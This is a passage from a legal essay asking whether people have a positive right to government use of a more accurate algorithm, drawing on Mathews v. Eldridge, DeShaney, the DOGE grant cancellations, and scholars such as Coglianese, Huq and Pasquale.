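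Coglianese thinks the public can like automation too. In The Regulatory Review, he points to eBay's automated dispute resolution system, whose users are more inclined to come back than customers who never had a dispute. But unlike a shopper who dislikes eBay, a benefit claimant cannot go to a rival agency. The economist Ben Zipperer said at a July 2026 panel that a company loses sales if its AI makes its product worse, but that there is "no profitability check on the public sector" (Government Executive, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*).

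Polls from 2026 show little sign that Americans are warming to AI. Most adults think it is developing too fast, and more feel negative than positive about it. These polls concern AI in general, so many of the answers may reflect fears about jobs or human survival. Someone could fear superintelligence and still want a computer to check her pension. But use of AI has grown enormously since 2022, so the polls are evidence against the idea that people will come to like it simply by getting used to it.

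### Language models

The conditions most easily fit a tool trained for one repeated task. A general-purpose language model such as ChatGPT answers almost any question, even if no one has tested it on that kind of question. In *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, Coglianese compares the results to the opinions of an overconfident cab driver. On New Year's Day 2026, Google's Gemini reported winners for two college football games that had not begun. One of the two teams later won, so a correct answer does not prove that the model had any basis for it.

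Coglianese also asked ChatGPT where the Environmental Protection Agency should set its air quality standard for ozone, which is now 70 parts per billion. ChatGPT recommended 60 and gave reasons. Coglianese argues that the agency could not lawfully adopt that number on that basis, because it sets only one national standard per pollutant and nobody can validate a one-off answer by counting how often such answers are right. Officials would still have to study the health evidence and compare the alternatives.

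Officials' one-off decisions are also unvalidated. Nobody can count how often EPA administrators are right about ozone, for example. Courts accept such decisions because of the evidence and reasoning in the record. A language model might help assemble that record, and researchers could test parts of its work, such as a forecast of hospital admissions. Officials would still have to decide how much cost to accept for cleaner air.

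The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, used AI without any of these safeguards. In early 2025, two DOGE staff members fed descriptions of hundreds of National Endowment for the Humanities grants into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. They wanted answers under 120 characters, according to Government Executive, and never told the model how they defined DEI, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*. Ascher (2026) reports in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* that the grants ChatGPT flagged included one for a whaling museum that wanted to offer an "inclusive" experience and one for a film about the Colfax Massacre, which it flagged because the event had affected Black civil rights.

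DOGE used these answers to justify canceling more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million. People had awarded the grants through a far more careful process. Expert panels, staff and an advisory council normally reviewed a proposal before the agency's chair decided.

In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), Judge McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. When the government tried to distance itself from ChatGPT's answers, Ascher recounts, the court replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the results, so the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

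DOGE's use of ChatGPT met almost none of the conditions that Coglianese and his co-authors set, from a precise goal to meaningful oversight. But McMahon's three grounds concerned DOGE's purpose and authority, not ChatGPT's accuracy. Even a model that identified DEI grants perfectly would have served the same unlawful purpose, so validating it could not have given anyone a right to demand its use.

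Language models have improved quickly through 2026, which helps most with repeated tasks that an agency can check. Coglianese told the July panel that language tools already sort public comments "rather effectively". But a benefits agency can't tell from high scores on general tests how often a model would misread its claimants' files. The agency can find out by giving the model old files with the outcomes removed and having reviewers check its decisions. It would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier replaced the model.

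Coglianese comes close to finding a positive right under existing law to tools that pass. He writes that deliberately failing to use an AI tool that testing had shown to be superior "would almost certainly prove to be arbitrary and capricious", the standard American courts use to set aside unreasoned agency decisions. "Almost certainly" seems too confident. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that judges may compel an agency to act only where the law requires a specific action, and benefits statutes rarely specify which software an agency must use. A claimant who was refused benefits might do better to argue that the agency ignored good evidence in her case. The agency could answer that the tool performs worse for people with records like hers.

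## What a positive right would change in due process

A claimant who finds no statute requiring the tool might turn to the Constitution. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments bar government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Procedural due process chiefly entitles people to notice and a chance to be heard. How much more they can demand depends partly on how often the existing procedure produces errors, so the availability of a more accurate tool could help their claim.

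### The test in Mathews v. Eldridge

George Eldridge was receiving Social Security disability benefits when a state agency decided, from a questionnaire and his medical reports, that he was no longer disabled. People in his position could reply in writing before the payments stopped, but they got a hearing only afterwards. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution did not require an earlier hearing. It told judges to weigh three things:

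1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the current procedures will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of "additional or substitute procedural safeguards";
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

The Court considered Eldridge's stake smaller than a welfare recipient's, because disability benefits do not depend on financial need and anyone who later wins receives back pay. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture and were sleeping in one bed. The two sides also disagreed about how often the agency was wrong, with reversal rates ranging from 3.3% to 58.6% depending on which decisions were counted. An agency that had tested a tool against its own officials could give a court much better figures.

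### A tool as a substitute safeguard

*Mathews* did not involve algorithms, so the following example is inferred from the wording of its test. Suppose an agency plans to stop the benefits of a woman with an ordinary work record. If officials wrongly stop benefits for 12% of such claimants and a tool would do so for 7%, she could argue that the tool is a "substitute" safeguard. She has as much at stake as Eldridge had, and the tool would cut her risk of a wrongful decision by about two-fifths. Running a program the agency already owns would cost almost nothing, but the expense of building one would count against her.

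The agency would probably answer that a tool is a way of deciding, not a procedure. Two later cases weaken that answer. In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the Court used the *Mathews* test to settle how strong the evidence must be before a state ends a parent's rights, which is also a rule about deciding. *Little v. Streater* (1981) is an even closer match. Connecticut made men in paternity suits pay for any blood tests they requested, and the man in this case was a prisoner who could not afford them. The tests of the time could clear more than 90% of wrongly named men. Applying *Mathews*, the Court held that the state could not deny him the tests for lack of money.

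*Little* shows that due process can require government to provide an accurate technology. But a blood test supplies evidence about a physical fact, and a judge still decided who the father was. The case is therefore stronger support for a right to present a tool's result to an official than for a right to have the tool decide.

To win, the woman would also need reliable error rates. Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, propose that agencies set aside a random set of cases for officials to decide without the tool. Random selection makes it unlikely that a difference in results comes from one side getting harder cases. But if everyone had a right to the tool, people in the comparison group could insist that it be used in their cases, and the agency would lose its evidence that the tool was still better. A legislature might have to let the agency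 keep a small comparison group despite the right.

*Mathews* would be less help to claimants with unusual records, for whom a generally accurate tool may do worse than officials. The Court said the risk of error in most cases, not the rare exceptions, should shape procedures. The test also favors algorithms more than a broader idea of fairness might, because it leaves little room for values other than accuracy. According to *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw complained in 1976 that the Court treated accuracy as the only purpose of procedure.

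### When human review adds errors

The same test can count against human review. In another invented case, a tool examines 10,000 people's benefits and makes 800 errors. Officials then review every decision, correcting 100 errors but introducing 300 new ones, which raises the total to 1,000.

Huq thinks this happens often. In 2005, the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, a very simple algorithm, advisory instead of binding. Differences between judges' sentences then grew, and in some places almost doubled. Huq also cites studies in which probation officers who overrode risk scores made the predictions less accurate. He calls procedure that does more harm than good "undue process", a phrase he borrows from another scholar.

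But *Mathews* concerns only wrongful deprivations, not all errors. Suppose that only people whose benefits the tool has stopped can ask for review. The reviewers may correct 100 wrongful terminations and wrongly restore 300 other people's benefits. Total errors rise by 200, but the review has saved 100 people from a wrongful loss without causing any. The 300 mistaken payments count among the government's costs, which a court could reasonably decide are worth bearing.

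Huq considers one-sided review like this and still objects. He argues that people with money or education may appeal more often than people with good cases, and that officials cannot easily tell honest appellants from dishonest ones. In bail cases, a mistaken reversal could lead to a violent crime. Those are good reasons to design appeals carefully, but his evidence about overrides doesn't show that appeals in general do harm. Overriding a score out of distrust is different from correcting a record found to be false. Huq's own example is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance. An automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and one conscientious person found the mistake by looking into her case.

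### Rights that restrain government

The main legal obstacle to a positive right is that the Constitution mostly restrains government and seldom requires it to act. In the early 1980s, officials in Winnebago County, Wisconsin, received repeated reports that Joshua DeShaney's father was beating him. A caseworker visited monthly for six months and recorded suspicious injuries to the boy's head, but did nothing more. In March 1984 the father beat Joshua, then four, into a coma and left him with permanent brain damage.

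In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County Department of Social Services* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court held, six to three, that the county had not violated Joshua's right to due process. The majority wrote that the due process clauses "generally confer no affirmative right to governmental aid", even aid that someone needs to stay alive. If a county today owned an excellent tool for spotting dangerous homes and did not use it, a child in Joshua's position would have no better claim than he did.

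*DeShaney* does not rule out the *Mathews* argument. Joshua's lawyers argued that the county had to protect him, whereas the woman on disability wants the government to be more careful before it takes away her benefits. New applicants have a weaker claim, because the Court said in 1986 that it had never held that they have a protected interest in benefits they do not yet receive. A constitutional right to an algorithm is therefore most plausible when the government is about to cut off a benefit, revoke a license or jail someone.

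The U.S. Supreme Court also recognized that government owes some care to people it has locked up, because they can't look after themselves. A prisoner might argue that this care includes software that diagnoses disease better than the prison doctor. But the prisoner would have to show "deliberate indifference" to a serious medical need, and carelessness is not enough. A prison that kept using ordinary diagnosis would rarely meet that standard.

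### A statute, or a duty of good government

A legislature could avoid most of these problems by creating the right itself, as states did with DNA testing. It could define the agency's duty specifically enough for a judge to enforce. For example, a statute might require the agency to run a tool for any claimant who asks, once the tool has outperformed officials in independent tests on that kind of claim.

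A statute on algorithms should say expressly who may sue and what a court can order, as *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005) shows. In that case, a mother sued a Colorado town because its police had not enforced a restraining order against her husband, who killed their three daughters. A state law appeared to require an arrest. The Supreme Court still read it as leaving the police discretion, and said that even an entitlement to enforcement would not necessarily have counted as property under the Constitution, according to LSU Law's *DeShaney v. Winnebago County Dept. of Soc. Serv*.

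A statute that doesn't mention algorithms can also lead a government to use one. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a machine-learning tool that predicted where its hazardous water pipes were. Huq notes that human judgment found the pipes far less often. The following year, the city agreed to use the model again as part of a lawsuit that residents and advocacy groups had brought under a federal drinking water law. The plaintiffs claimed a right to safe water, and the algorithm was a good way to provide it.

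Coglianese and Lobel propose a broader duty in "Algorithmic Administration as Constitutional Governance", which Lobel described as forthcoming in December 2024. According to her summary, they argue that agencies have a constitutional duty to ensure good government, and so should automate when automated systems are more efficient and achieve public goals better. This duty would apply to every agency without new legislation. Coglianese laid some of the groundwork in *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021), where he suggested that responsible automation might serve expert decision-making and democratic accountability better than current practice does.

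A duty to govern well may be a good basis for arguing with an agency head, but a claimant would have trouble enforcing it. The agency would owe the duty to the public as a whole, and it could always answer that some other improvement, such as hiring more caseworkers, was a better use of its money. After *DeShaney*, a judge would also ask where the Constitution obliges government to provide the best service it can. A statute gives the claimant a firmer right, though only for the program it covers.

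### Huq's four grounds

The case for a positive right is harder to make if people have a general right to a human decision. *A Right to a Human Decision* examines four possible grounds for such a general right and finds that none supports it.

Huq finds the argument from accuracy the easiest to reject. Courts already accept some mistakes, since they convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt rather than certainty. If a machine makes fewer mistakes across all the cases it handles, accuracy is a reason to use it. Huq worries more about errors that fall mainly on one race or sex. Researchers have shown that a tool generally cannot equalize every common measure of error between groups, so somebody has to choose which measure matters most, even if officials decide the cases instead.

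People may also want to take part in a decision and give their own reasons. Huq doubts that officials always treat them with more respect than a machine would. An overworked official may judge a claimant in minutes, come to dislike them and discuss their failings in front of others. Where the law makes eligibility depend on a fixed list of facts, neither an official nor a machine can consider other reasons. If a tool leaves out a fact that matters, Huq would rather fix the tool for everyone than correct one case at a time. This is a sound way to run a program, but it offers little to someone whose benefits stop today because of a wrong entry in her file.

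A third possibility is that the state must reason about each person as an individual. Huq replies that police stops and the Supreme Court's refusals to hear appeals often come without reasons, and that a tool's designers do their reasoning in advance, when they choose its goal and data. He concedes more on individual treatment. Suppose a laptop displays a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, in another room, can reasonably bet that the screen is blue, but a friend looking at it has better evidence, because the friend would see if it were another color. Huq argues that evidence like the friend's matters when the state punishes past acts, since people have little reason to behave if statistics alone can convict them. Predictions don't need such evidence, he says, and most government tools make predictions. However, a defendant jailed because of a prediction may see little difference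 between that and punishment.

Finally, automation may affect society at large. Because automated decisions take fewer resources, the state could be encouraged to make more of them. Officials may also trust machines too readily, and power may shift to whoever holds the data. Huq shares the worry about power but thinks that scattered individuals opting out of algorithms would do little to reduce it. He prefers auditing the tools and reducing the concentration of power directly.

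Huq tentatively suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. Besides giving accurate percentages, the machine would have to avoid flawed training data, meet common industry standards, and respect due process, privacy and equality. This right would let someone judged by a machine demand a good one. It falls short of a positive algorithm right because it would not obviously let someone stuck with a slow and careless official demand a machine at all.

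Coglianese goes further in his 2024 essay, *A Right to a Better Decision*, where he reads Huq as saying that people should insist on better decisions, "whether by humans or by machines". That standard would also give the person with the careless official grounds for complaint. He adds in The Regulatory Review that many people might prefer automation to perfunctory treatment or years of waiting. He also says that the explanation due process requires varies with the decision.

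Coglianese writes that a superior machine provides "at least a prima facie case against" a right to worse human decisions. This supports letting the agency use the machine, but requiring the agency to use it takes a further argument, such as the one from *Mathews*.

### Objections that would defeat the right

Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, argues that due process requires at least a chance to explain one's case, judgment by a human, an explanation of the judgment, and an appeal. He worries that courts, which usually let agencies reorganize their procedures, will come to accept mere imitations of justice. One of his examples is a robot that recognizes a trespasser's face, reaches a verdict on the spot, and sends it by text message.

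If judgment by a human being is essential, nobody can have a right to be judged by a tool alone. Huq replies in *A Right to a Human Decision* that due process demands little about the form of a hearing. Judge Henry Friendly, in a classic 1975 article, saw no reason why some hearings could not be conducted entirely in writing. But somebody still has to read the submissions, and Huq concedes that a hearing without such a person is arguably hard to make sense of. Pasquale therefore raises a serious objection to the strongest positive right, under which the tool's answer is final, but his objection does not apply to a right to have an official consider the tool's result.

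Huq himself would keep machines out of decisions that have a moral component or depend on outcomes nobody can measure well. This counts against any right, strong or weak, to an algorithm in those decisions. A court deciding whether a parent's failings justify taking away a child must make a moral judgment as well as predict harm, and no test could show that a tool makes that judgment better than the judge does. A claimant could at most demand the tool for the prediction.

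### Objections that would shape the right

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, law professors at Colorado and Berkeley, argue for a right to contest decisions made with AI. For that right to mean much, a claimant has to know that a tool was involved, learn enough to find its mistake, and reach someone who can change the result. A statute could give people all of this along with the tool. It could also limit the new errors that Huq fears by confining appeals to false or missing facts and making the agency publish how often its reviewers turn right decisions into wrong ones.

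Brandon Garrett, who co-wrote *DNA and Distrust*, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin object to black boxes in criminal justice, meaning models whose workings are secret or too complicated to follow. They argue that interpretable models can usually perform equally well. In Rudin's research, a short list of rules using only age, sex and number of past offenses predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, and a defendant can check every step of such a list. If Garrett and Rudin are right about most government tasks, a positive right to an accurate tool need not deprive anyone of an explanation. Where a black box is more accurate, the legislature would have to decide how many extra errors to accept in exchange for an explanation.

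Courts have so far accepted less. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let a judge consider a COMPAS score at sentencing even though the defendant could not see how the program worked. The court reasoned that he could check the facts that went into the score and that a judge could not treat it as the determinative factor. But a defendant who knows only the inputs cannot tell whether the program gave one of them too much weight.

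Francisco Arteaga's case shows how such secrecy can harm a defendant. After an armed robbery at a New Jersey store in 2019, a state intelligence center ran an image from the security footage through facial recognition and found no match. Detectives then sent footage to the New York Police Department, which named Arteaga as a possible match, and two witnesses picked him out of photo arrays. The trial judge refused to make prosecutors disclose details such as which software the police had used, how often it made mistakes and whether anyone had edited the image. Without those details, Arteaga's lawyers could not properly argue that the software had led detectives to the wrong man before the witnesses saw any photographs. An appeals court ordered the disclosure in 2023. Someone who demands that the government use an algorithm needs the same information, because the result may go against them.

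Written reasons are becoming easier to produce and so less informative. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses the referees who hear unemployment appeals in Nevada, and the risk that AI gives overworked officials recommendations they can rubber-stamp. Predictive AI can match a new case to old ones and recommend a result, and a language model can then write reasons for it. Those reasons may be persuasive even if they played no part in the result. A positive right should therefore entitle people to know the factors that actually determined the outcome, which are much easier to provide with an interpretable model.

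In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese warns that even a smarter and more accountable automated government might be less empathic, though he does not think today's bureaucracies are especially warm. Huq answers that sympathetic officials can also be biased, and that reforming a tool centrally can reduce bias for everybody. An agency could also let the tool decide routine claims and have its staff use the time saved to talk to claimants, explain decisions and help with appeals. But a budget office may prefer to cut the staff, so a legislature that wanted this arrangement would have to require it by statute and fund it.
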